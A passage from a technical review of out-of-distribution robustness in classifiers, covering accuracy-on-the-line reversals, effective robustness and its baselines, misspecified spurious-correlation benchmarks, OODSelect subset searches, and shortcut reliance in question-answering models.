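A model's ID accuracy can therefore rise while its OOD accuracy falls. If M rises from 90% to 94% and m falls from 60% to 50%, ID accuracy rises from 87% to 89.6% and OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 72%.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted accuracy on the minority subpopulation against accuracy on the majority. The points followed a curve they call a "moon shape". Plotting on a probit scale straightened the curve for the three datasets without a spurious correlation, in agreement with Miller and colleagues. The other three datasets had a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Their curves stayed bent on the probit scale, and over part of the range, models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy.

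They also tested the cause directly by using four CIFAR-10 classes and strengthening the link between the label and a misleading feature, while keeping the number of training images and the group sizes fixed. The relation curved more as the link grew stronger. This controlled comparison is better evidence about the cause than the differences between the six datasets, which vary in many other ways.

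### Memorised errors can reverse the slope

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data can also produce a negative slope. They trained more than 400 networks, using a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
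|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Wrong labels added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Wrong labels added with probability 0.5 | No (early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks) | Positive but weaker |

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to distinguish the mislabelled image from correctly labelled ones, and it often has to use nuisance features (details irrelevant to the task) to do so. These features do little harm on in-distribution data, but if many of them shift together in new data, their small effects can add up and change the prediction. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, in which the lower bound on out-of-distribution error grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses.

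In the simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it also contained more wrong labels to memorise. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, the slope turned negative only at higher noise levels. The noise added to the satellite images was severe, and the reversal also needed the spurious correlation. Carefully labelled datasets such as CIFAR-10 are therefore unlikely to show the reversal, though data scraped from the web with automatic labels might.

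More recent work has found that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well on some shifts and poorly on others. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image shifts, again found that ID and OOD accuracy rise together, and that ID accuracy explains why larger models do better. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found ID accuracy to be the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, but a weak and inconsistent one when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on the classes of CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result limits where the pattern applies but doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because new classes are a different problem from new images of the same classes.

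### A good fit can leave the best models unsorted

Even an R² of 0.995 isn't enough to determine which of two leading models is better OOD. R² depends on how far the models fall from the line relative to the spread of all their accuracies, and that spread is very wide in a testbed that runs from nearest neighbours to the best networks.

Suppose the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 probit units. With an R² of 0.995, the distances from the line have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.005, or about 0.035. Two models with ID accuracies of 97.0% and 97.2% are only 0.030 units apart. If the slope is 1 and the distances are independent and normally distributed, the model with the lower ID accuracy has the higher OOD accuracy about 27% of the time.

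The 2018 results show the same effect. The rank correlation between the old and new tests is 0.98 across all 30 models (1 would mean an identical order), 0.70 for the ten models that led on the old test, and 0.10 for the top five, which were within about 0.2 points of one another. Some of this reshuffling is sampling error, since the new test has only about 2,000 images. On ImageNet, which had 10,000 new images, the model that led the original test came third on the new one and the model that had been fourth came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test.

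A single correlation can also hide a change of direction among the most accurate models, which are the ones developers usually choose between. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found this in OOD detection, the separate task of flagging unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, but the correlation over all models hid the change. In Teney and colleagues' results for yearbook portraits, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, but there was a small trade-off between them among the most accurate models.

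### Is it enough to improve ID accuracy?

Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should not work only on ID performance. Some shifts show no linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, and where there is a trend, better pretraining data may lift a model above it. Wenzel and colleagues, however, advise practitioners who want robustness to focus mainly on reducing ID error. Teney and colleagues object that following this advice can hide its failures, because researchers who keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy will never see one that gave up some ID accuracy for a larger gain on shifted data.

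Improving ID accuracy is a sensible default for shifts like those to CIFAR-10.2 or ImageNetV2, especially when the candidate models differ by several points. ID accuracy is a poor guide when the candidates are nearly tied, when the training labels are noisy, or when a feature such as the background may predict the label only in the training data. In those cases, developers need their own shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. A team with scans from four hospitals would therefore benefit from keeping one hospital out of training and comparing its candidate models on that hospital's scans.

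## Effective robustness: measuring a model against the trend

Where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, a training method can raise a model's score on shifted data just by making it better at the original task. That gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to the shift. To separate these two effects, Taori and colleagues proposed measuring *effective robustness* in 2020. They defined it as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy, using the trend among baseline models.

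### Why a method needs two measures

Let acc₁(f) be the ID accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) its OOD accuracy. The baseline function β(x) gives the OOD accuracy to expect at an ID accuracy of x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and model B scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but it drops 14 points from its ID score, compared with 5 for A. If the trend predicts OOD scores of 62% for A and 76% for B, then A's effective robustness is 13 points and B's is zero.

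A method that turned B into A would raise effective robustness and still leave the user with a worse model on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, the plain OOD gain when a method turns a model f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

This happens in practice with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. On a video test that counts a classifier as right only if it is also right on similar neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate on average, even under the shift.

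Relative robustness isn't enough by itself either, because any improvement in ID accuracy tends to raise it. The two measures are linked by

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket is the gain that the trend predicts from better ID accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness.

### Cutout on CIFAR-10.1

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2018, new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.51%, can serve as β. Shake-Shake with Cutout scored 97.1% on the old images, so the line predicts 91.8% on the new ones. It scored 93.0%, which is 1.2 points higher. But the 95% interval around that score runs from 94.0% down to the predicted 91.8%, so this is weak evidence of any effective robustness, even before allowing for error in the line.

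The same table has two networks with and without Cutout. All figures below come from rounded accuracies.

| Network | Old → new, without Cutout | Old → new, with Cutout | Relative robustness | Predicted by the trend | Change in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 97.0% → 91.4% | 97.1% → 93.0% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% → 89.7% | 97.0% → 92.0% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

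Cutout improved accuracy on the new images more for the Wide ResNet than for Shake-Shake, but about three quarters of the Wide ResNet's gain would be expected of any model with the same rise in ID accuracy. Almost all of Shake-Shake's gain exceeds what its rise in ID accuracy would predict. The benefit did not appear on ImageNetV2, where Taori and colleagues list an effective robustness of −0.65 points for a ResNet-50 with Cutout and −0.77 for a plain one.

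### What 204 models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 standard ImageNet models and measured the rest of their 204 models against it, which had either a robustness intervention, such as special data augmentation, or much more training data. Among these models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

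Some individual corruptions were better predictors, but training on them didn't necessarily help. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy on such images, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video frames it lost 18 points, nearly as many as the ordinary network's 19.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and about 1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. The amount of data alone can't explain this, because a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images collected by Google had an effective robustness of −0.2. The gains were also small. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, the most accurate model in the study, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6.

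### Where synthetic training did help

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, published the same year, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reported clear cases in which synthetic alterations improved robustness to natural shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 with two kinds of augmentation. AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes each training image through an image-processing network with randomly distorted weights. Together they cut the error rate on ImageNet-R, the test set of paintings, toys and embroidery, from 63.9% to 53.2%. Error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better ID accuracy can't explain the gain.

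They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The two augmentations lowered error on these from 58.7% to 51.7%, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. But on images of shopfronts in France, AugMix lowered error by only 1.3 points and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. On clothing photographs with changed size, viewpoint or zoom, no method improved OOD results much beyond what its ID results explained.

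The two teams' measurements are compatible. When Taori and colleagues added the augmented networks to their own testbed, they found 10 to 11 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Synthetic training can therefore help with natural shift, though Taori and colleagues' claim that it often doesn't still holds. It seems to help most when the natural shift changes texture or sharpness, as the artificial alterations do.

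Later results also suggest that robustness depends on the kind of shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, on different selections of images. The selection strongly affected effective robustness on ImageNet-R and sketches but hardly affected it on natural photographs. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) measured effective robustness for one visual factor at a time by comparing accuracy on images with that factor to overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on six of ten factors but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. The evidence fits well with an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model governs it. This variation between shifts makes effective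 robustness averaged over many test sets hard to interpret.

### Which models set the baseline

An effective robustness of zero means "as good as the baseline models", so the value depends on which models count as baselines. Taori and colleagues include only models trained on the standard ImageNet data without robustness in mind. Applying this rule still takes judgement. They class networks trained with AutoAugment, which alters training images by learned rules, as standard, but those trained with Cutout as interventions. The CIFAR-10.1 line above was fitted with both Cutout networks included, which moves the line slightly towards them and so reduces their surplus over it. Values from papers with different baselines are not comparable, and a method that was above the trend in 2020 might be on a trend fitted to today's ordinary models.

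Standard models also scatter around their trend. Taori and colleagues list several ResNet-50s with ordinary training, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 runs from −0.77 to +0.31 points, a range about as large as EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent's 1.1-point surplus. With 10,000 images, ImageNetV2 also has a sampling error of about 0.8 points at that model's accuracy. A surplus of a point or so from one trained network is therefore weak evidence that its method improves robustness. Several training runs with and without the method would be much stronger evidence.

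### The shape of the fit, and what lies beyond it

Taori and colleagues fit a straight line after putting both accuracies on the logit scale, ln(a / (1 − a)), which works much like the probit scale. Fitting the 30 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 in this way gives

logit(new accuracy) ≈ 0.84 × logit(old accuracy) − 0.49.

The table compares its predictions with those of the line through the raw percentages.

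| Accuracy on the old images | Raw line predicts | Logit line predicts | Actual new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% (Shake-Shake with Cutout) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 82.0% (AlexNet) | 67.3% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| 99.5% (hypothetical) | 95.7% | 98.1% | – |

The choice of scale hardly matters for Shake-Shake, but it changes the surplus for AlexNet, at the bottom of the range, from 1.6 points to 0.4. On the raw scale, AlexNet would have a higher effective robustness than Shake-Shake with Cutout.

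The two lines are further apart outside the range of the 30 models. If a network scored 99.5% on the old images and 97% on the new ones, its effective robustness would be +1.3 points by the raw line and −1.1 by the logit line. The results from the 30 models don't show which line is right there, because none of the models scored above 97.1% on the old images.

The same problem affects the ImageNet results. The most accurate standard model in Taori and colleagues' list reached 84.7% on ImageNet, while EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent reached 88.3%. Calculating its surplus requires extending the line 3.6 points beyond the standard models, so the surplus could partly reflect a bend in the trend. New methods are often tested on the most accurate models available, where the baseline is based on the fewest models.

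A single line sometimes clearly does not fit the trend. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and models with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit separate lines below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy. For language models, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports linear, piecewise linear and V-shaped relations between ID and OOD performance, depending on the model's size, its training and the task. Where there is no trend, as on the tumour images of Camelyon17, β does not usefully predict OOD performance, so a surplus over it means little.

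### Changing the ID test set can reverse the verdict

Effective robustness also assumes that one test set measures ID accuracy for every model. That was reasonable when nearly all models were trained on ImageNet, but researchers kept making this assumption for models trained on other data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), for example, measures such models against the trend among standard ImageNet models.

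Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, so YFCC training seemed to give more robustness. When they used held-out YFCC images instead, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher.

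The reversal occurs because a model has an advantage on test images like those it was trained on. Suppose an ImageNet model and a YFCC model both score 60% on ImageNet. The YFCC model reached that score without the advantage, so it is probably the better classifier in general and will tend to score higher on a third dataset, which makes it look more robust. If the two models are instead matched on YFCC images, the YFCC model has the advantage, and the ImageNet model will tend to look more robust for the same reason.

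As a remedy, Shi and colleagues predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on the other training source:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b.

This is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. They repeated the study with 15 million captioned images from LAION, another web collection. The table gives the average effective robustness, in points, over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

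| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet as the only ID set | Both ID sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The plane also fits better. On ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. The change was smaller on ImageNetV2, where a single ID set already gave an R² of 0.992.

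Shi and colleagues then tested downloaded models that they had not used in the fit. Adding the second ID set reduced the average surplus of the LAION-trained models from 22.6 points to 1.3. These models were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, so most but not all of their apparent robustness disappeared there.

### What the plane can hide

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. Under their definition, the numbers mostly support this. But a plane can also absorb a real advantage. Write L for the logit of an accuracy, and suppose that ImageNet models follow L(OOD) = L(x) − a, while YFCC models follow L(OOD) = L(x) − a + g, where g is a true benefit of YFCC training. Suppose also that L(y) − L(x) is −d for every ImageNet model and +d for every YFCC model. Then the plane

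L(OOD) = L(x) + (g / 2d) × (L(y) − L(x)) − a + g/2

fits both groups perfectly, however large g is. The difference between the two ID accuracies reveals which data a model learned from, so the fit can treat the benefit of that data as part of the trend. Models trained on mixtures don't solve this if the benefit grows in step with the share of YFCC images.

The reversal is therefore the stronger finding, because it shows that a surplus measured with one ID set can come from the choice of that set. The near-zero values on the plane show that the two ID accuracies together predict OOD accuracy well, but the training data may still have affected robustness.

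The remedy also has practical limits, most of which Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data. It handles two training sources at a time, and adding others would require training many more models for the fit. The labels in their YFCC and LAION test sets were generated automatically from captions, so some will be wrong. They recommend keeping the single-ID measure for models that share one training set.

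Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) knew of this result but still used ImageNet as the only ID set in *Interpreting CLIP*, because CLIP's advantage over other models is clear there. That choice suits their goal of finding internal features that go with this advantage. It doesn't answer the objection, so their results are best read as applying to robustness relative to ImageNet.

### A ratio with the same name

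Crabbé and colleagues also report a simpler measure, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and find that it gives similar conclusions for their models. Ponnock (2026) uses this ratio in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* and calls it "effective robustness", but notes that the term usually means something else.

The ratio does not control for ID accuracy. On the raw CIFAR-10.1 line, a model with 85% on the old images is expected to score 72.2% on the new ones, a ratio of 0.85. A model with 97% is expected to score 91.6%, a ratio of 0.94. Both models are exactly on the trend, so they have zero effective robustness in the original sense, but the ratio makes the more accurate model look more robust.

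Ponnock's results show that the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about real models. He trained small image classifiers to copy the attention maps of a teacher network, which record how the network combines information from different parts of an image. Across 15 training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978). Effective robustness under the original definition tended to fall with longer training, so whether longer training appears to help depends on the definition used.

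His main comparisons avoid the conflict by using models with equal or nearly equal ID accuracy, saved at different points in training. At equal ID accuracy, the ratio and the surplus over the trend rank models in the same order, and nobody has to choose baseline models or a curve. The ID test set still has to suit the training data of every model compared.

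## Whether a benchmark contains the shift it is meant to test

Researchers often use OOD benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious correlations. A benchmark can reveal this only if the correlation changes between the training and test data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, gives the standard example of cows that stand on green grass in the training photographs and in a desert in the test photographs.

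Suppose a model is trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time on this data. The test photographs come from another country, with new breeds and a new camera, but 93% of the cows still stand on grass and 93% of the camels on sand. The model therefore scores 93% and ranks above a second model that ignores the ground and recognises 90% of the animals. If the test photographs had shown half of each species on grass and half on sand, the first model would have scored 50% and the second 90%.

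The test set from the other country is a misspecified benchmark, meaning its shift does not change the correlations it is meant to test. It may still be a good test of new breeds and cameras. It is misleading only when someone cites the 93% as evidence that the model doesn't depend on grass.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model trained on the dataset learned to detect the tube. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, such a model will do well there too, but it will still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

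### How far a correlation has to fall

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a test is reliable only if, out of distribution, the non-causal correlation reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio falls sufficiently, so a change in the correlation isn't always enough.

A small model shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier receives a shape feature, y + noise, and a ground feature, b × y + noise. The two noise terms are independent and standard normal, and b = 1 in the training data. A classifier that uses only the shape has an accuracy of Φ(1) for any b. Adding the two features is the best rule on the training distribution, and a classifier that does this has an accuracy of Φ((1 + b)/√2).

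| Strength of the ground feature in the test data (b) | Shape only | Shape and ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 (no correlation) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The ground feature can lose more than half its strength before the classifier that uses it scores below the other one. If b stays at 1 and the noise in the ground feature increases instead, the noise's standard deviation has to reach about 1.7 times its original value before the two classifiers tie. A benchmark can therefore weaken a spurious correlation considerably and still give higher scores to models that use it.

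### The argument from accuracy on the line

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which they also presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks have this fault. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A model that exploits a spurious correlation gains accuracy on ID data and should lose accuracy where the correlation fails.
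2. A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations should therefore score a model that uses every correlation in the training data below one that uses only the stable correlations.
3. It does so only if the shift reverses the spurious correlations or weakens them enough.
4. On such a benchmark, models that gain ID accuracy from spurious features lose OOD accuracy, so accuracy on the line disappears.
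5. Most leading OOD datasets still show accuracy on the line, and ordinary training (ERM) often gives the highest OOD accuracy on them.
6. Most of these datasets therefore don't contain the shift they are meant to test.

If the argument is right, the benchmarks could not have revealed harm from spurious correlations, even though many researchers had taken the line as a sign that such correlations rarely do harm in practice.

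The fourth step depends on which models the researchers test. In the cow-and-camel model, suppose that every classifier gives the shape and the ground equal weight, but that some read the shape better than others. If m is the strength of the shape feature and the ground is unrelated to the label in the OOD test data, ID accuracy is Φ((m + 1)/√2) and OOD accuracy is Φ(m/√2). Every classifier loses the same 0.71 units on the probit scale, so the points form a perfect line even though the shift is harmful. At m = 1.5, such a classifier falls from 96.1% to 85.6%, while one that used only the shape would score 93.3% on both tests. The shape-only classifier would appear above the line only if someone had trained it and included it in the comparison.

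A linear relationship between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is good evidence that a benchmark is misspecified only if the models differ in how much they rely on the suspect feature. Teney and colleagues found that earlier studies lacked this variety.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, a software suite that includes PACS. They classed most as misspecified for spurious correlations and only a few as well specified. They also examined Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments from news sites. According to Stanford HAI, they found that spurious correlations are a concern for language models too.

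### Putting the shift into a benchmark

Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, has the required reversal by design. The colour agrees with the label on 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. Researchers hold out each domain in turn. A model that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%, and the 60% average would hide its failure on the third domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for standard methods, with accuracy high on the first two domains and poor on the third.

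The same paper also tests the effect of adding a fourth domain. When colour agreed with the label on 70% of its images, the worst score stayed far below the typical one. When colour mostly pointed to the wrong label, as in the third domain, the gap became much smaller. The models tested on the third domain had then been trained on images with a reversed link between colour and label. So whether a benchmark is well specified depends on its training domains as well as its test domain.

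Training domains also determine whether a method can pass at all. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show for linear models with normally distributed features that the diversity of the training domains matters more than their number. If the spurious features behave identically in every domain, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. For example, if cows stand on grass at every farm in the training data, adding more such farms doesn't teach a model to ignore the grass. A fair benchmark therefore has to vary the correlation somewhat between training domains before breaking it in the test domain.

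Coloured digits are artificial, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for "natural interventions", such as a pandemic. A pandemic changes who goes to hospital and why, so it can break old correlations without a benchmark designer altering the data. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they also advise preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, not relying on averages across datasets, and reconsidering how models are selected when the evaluation data don't reflect the intended use.

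Even a well-specified benchmark tests only the correlations it breaks, so a model that passes may still rely on others. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises the common assumption that a dataset contains a single shortcut, and notes that Waterbirds, the most widely used dataset of this kind, tests only the background.

### Searching for the images that an average hides

Averages can also hide failures within one test set. Suppose 70% of the test photographs are ordinary and 30% are unusual. Model A classifies 80% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the unusual ones correctly, while model B gets 90% and 40% right. B has the higher overall accuracy, 75% to A's 71%, even though it is worse on the unusual photographs. If B also has the higher ID accuracy, the two models fit the accuracy-on-the-line pattern.

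In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what they have in common. They train many models on the ID data and record whether model i classifies OOD example j correctly (Zᵢⱼ = 1) or not (Zᵢⱼ = 0). A vector s marks each example as inside the subset (1) or outside it (0), so model i's accuracy on the subset is Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ. For a chosen subset size S, they look for the s that minimises

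corr(Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), Φ⁻¹(subset accuracy)), subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = S,

where corr is the Pearson correlation across models.

Nobody can check every possible subset. They therefore let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), Φ⁻¹(subset accuracy)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size. To avoid fitting the quirks of particular networks, they split the models at random, using 60% to find the subset, 20% to choose the best version of the search, and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations.

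They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they list as reversed for each dataset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Dataset | Correlation on all OOD examples | Reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
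|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (five object classes) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
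| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models were trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth, from a single institution. For the subset of 55,000 X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues plot a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.86 for the full set, but their detailed results give −0.46 for the same subset. The reversal is clearer on 50,000 X-rays, where the correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is −0.87.

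The other results vary in strength. On 1,000 photographs from Terra Incognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 to −0.77, but the rank correlation is only −0.22. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation stays positive, so a few outlying models probably account for the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlations, which is true for the X-rays but not for every dataset.

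A reversed subset can also contain 77% of the X-rays even though better models do worse on far fewer of them. Suppose a stronger model's accuracy is 6 points lower than a weaker model's on 30,000 images, 5 points higher on another 25,000, and 15 points higher on the remaining 16,433. The first two groups together form a reversed subset with 77% of the images, because the stronger model is 1 point less accurate on them but 2.7 points more accurate on the full set. Yet it does worse only on the first group, which is 42% of the images.

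### Would any search find a reversed subset?

One objection to OODSelect is that a search for reversed subsets will find them whether or not the data contain a spurious correlation. Terra Incognita has 6,122 test photographs, so there are an enormous number of possible subsets of 1,000, and the method picks the most reversed one it can find.

Testing on unseen models answers part of this objection. If the reversal came from chance errors of the models used in the search, it should disappear on other models, but it persists on most of the datasets. For the X-rays, it also persisted, though with a different strength, when the two groups of models came from separate families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. But the search and the final test use the same images, so the result applies to these particular images, and new ones from the same camera might not contain a similar group.

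Random subsets keep a strong positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so subset size doesn't explain the reversal. But drawing at random involves no search, so this control can't rule out that the search itself produced the reversal. Running the same search on held-out ID images, where there is no shift, would be more informative. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, a reversal could not count as evidence of a harmful shift.

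The third control checks whether OODSelect merely finds hard or mislabelled examples, by using the images that the most models misclassify. The correlation on these images is usually near zero. For many of the smaller subsets it is exactly zero, probably because every model gets every image wrong, so accuracy cannot vary. Some larger subsets have negative correlations, such as −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays. On VLCS, the correlation is −0.23 for the 800 hardest images and −0.33 for OODSelect's 800, but the standard errors are about 0.17, so the two are hard to tell apart.

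Wrong test labels could produce a reversal without any shortcut. If a bobcat is labelled "cat", better models will more often answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong, while weaker ones may say "cat" by mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on the ID data, and found correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected images. This is evidence against wrong labels as the main explanation, because they should have penalised the better vision-language models too. The team warns against treating the correlations as evidence of robustness, since both the ID data and the selected images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

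The results of Sanyal and colleagues suggest that wrong labels in the training data may also cause a reversal. Even a real reversal therefore does not prove that models rely on one identifiable shortcut.

It helps if the selected images have something recognisable in common. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones show centred bobcats in daylight. On the X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest), as MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* also reports. X-rays with no finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the search didn't simply collect one class.

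Other subsets are harder to interpret. When the team asked AI models to describe what set the VLCS subset apart, one answer was "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS contains birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The team concedes that these descriptions are not reliable.

The X-ray and Civil Comments results are good evidence that an average can hide large groups on which better models do worse, but the evidence from PACS, VLCS and hospital 5 is weak. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using the large subsets as evaluation targets, but these subsets, like ImageNet-A, are biased against models that resemble the ones used to select the images. Developers can more safely use the subsets to decide which images to inspect.

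### Checking OOD tests against known shortcuts

Researchers can check whether an OOD test detects a model's reliance on shortcuts by measuring that reliance separately. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this for models that answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage. All the models were trained on the SQuAD dataset. Some were among the most downloaded models for the task, and the team trained the others.

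They studied five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase because it is close to words from the question. For each, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then compared the ranking of models by average reliance with their ranking by accuracy on each dataset, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

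To find out whether the datasets share shortcuts, they also trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each one and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
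| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

An in-distribution test was a much better guide to models' reliance on shortcuts than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. Even a dataset whose ranking agrees well overall with shortcut reliance can mislead at the top, where the choice of model matters most. Someone who picked the leading model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could get one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

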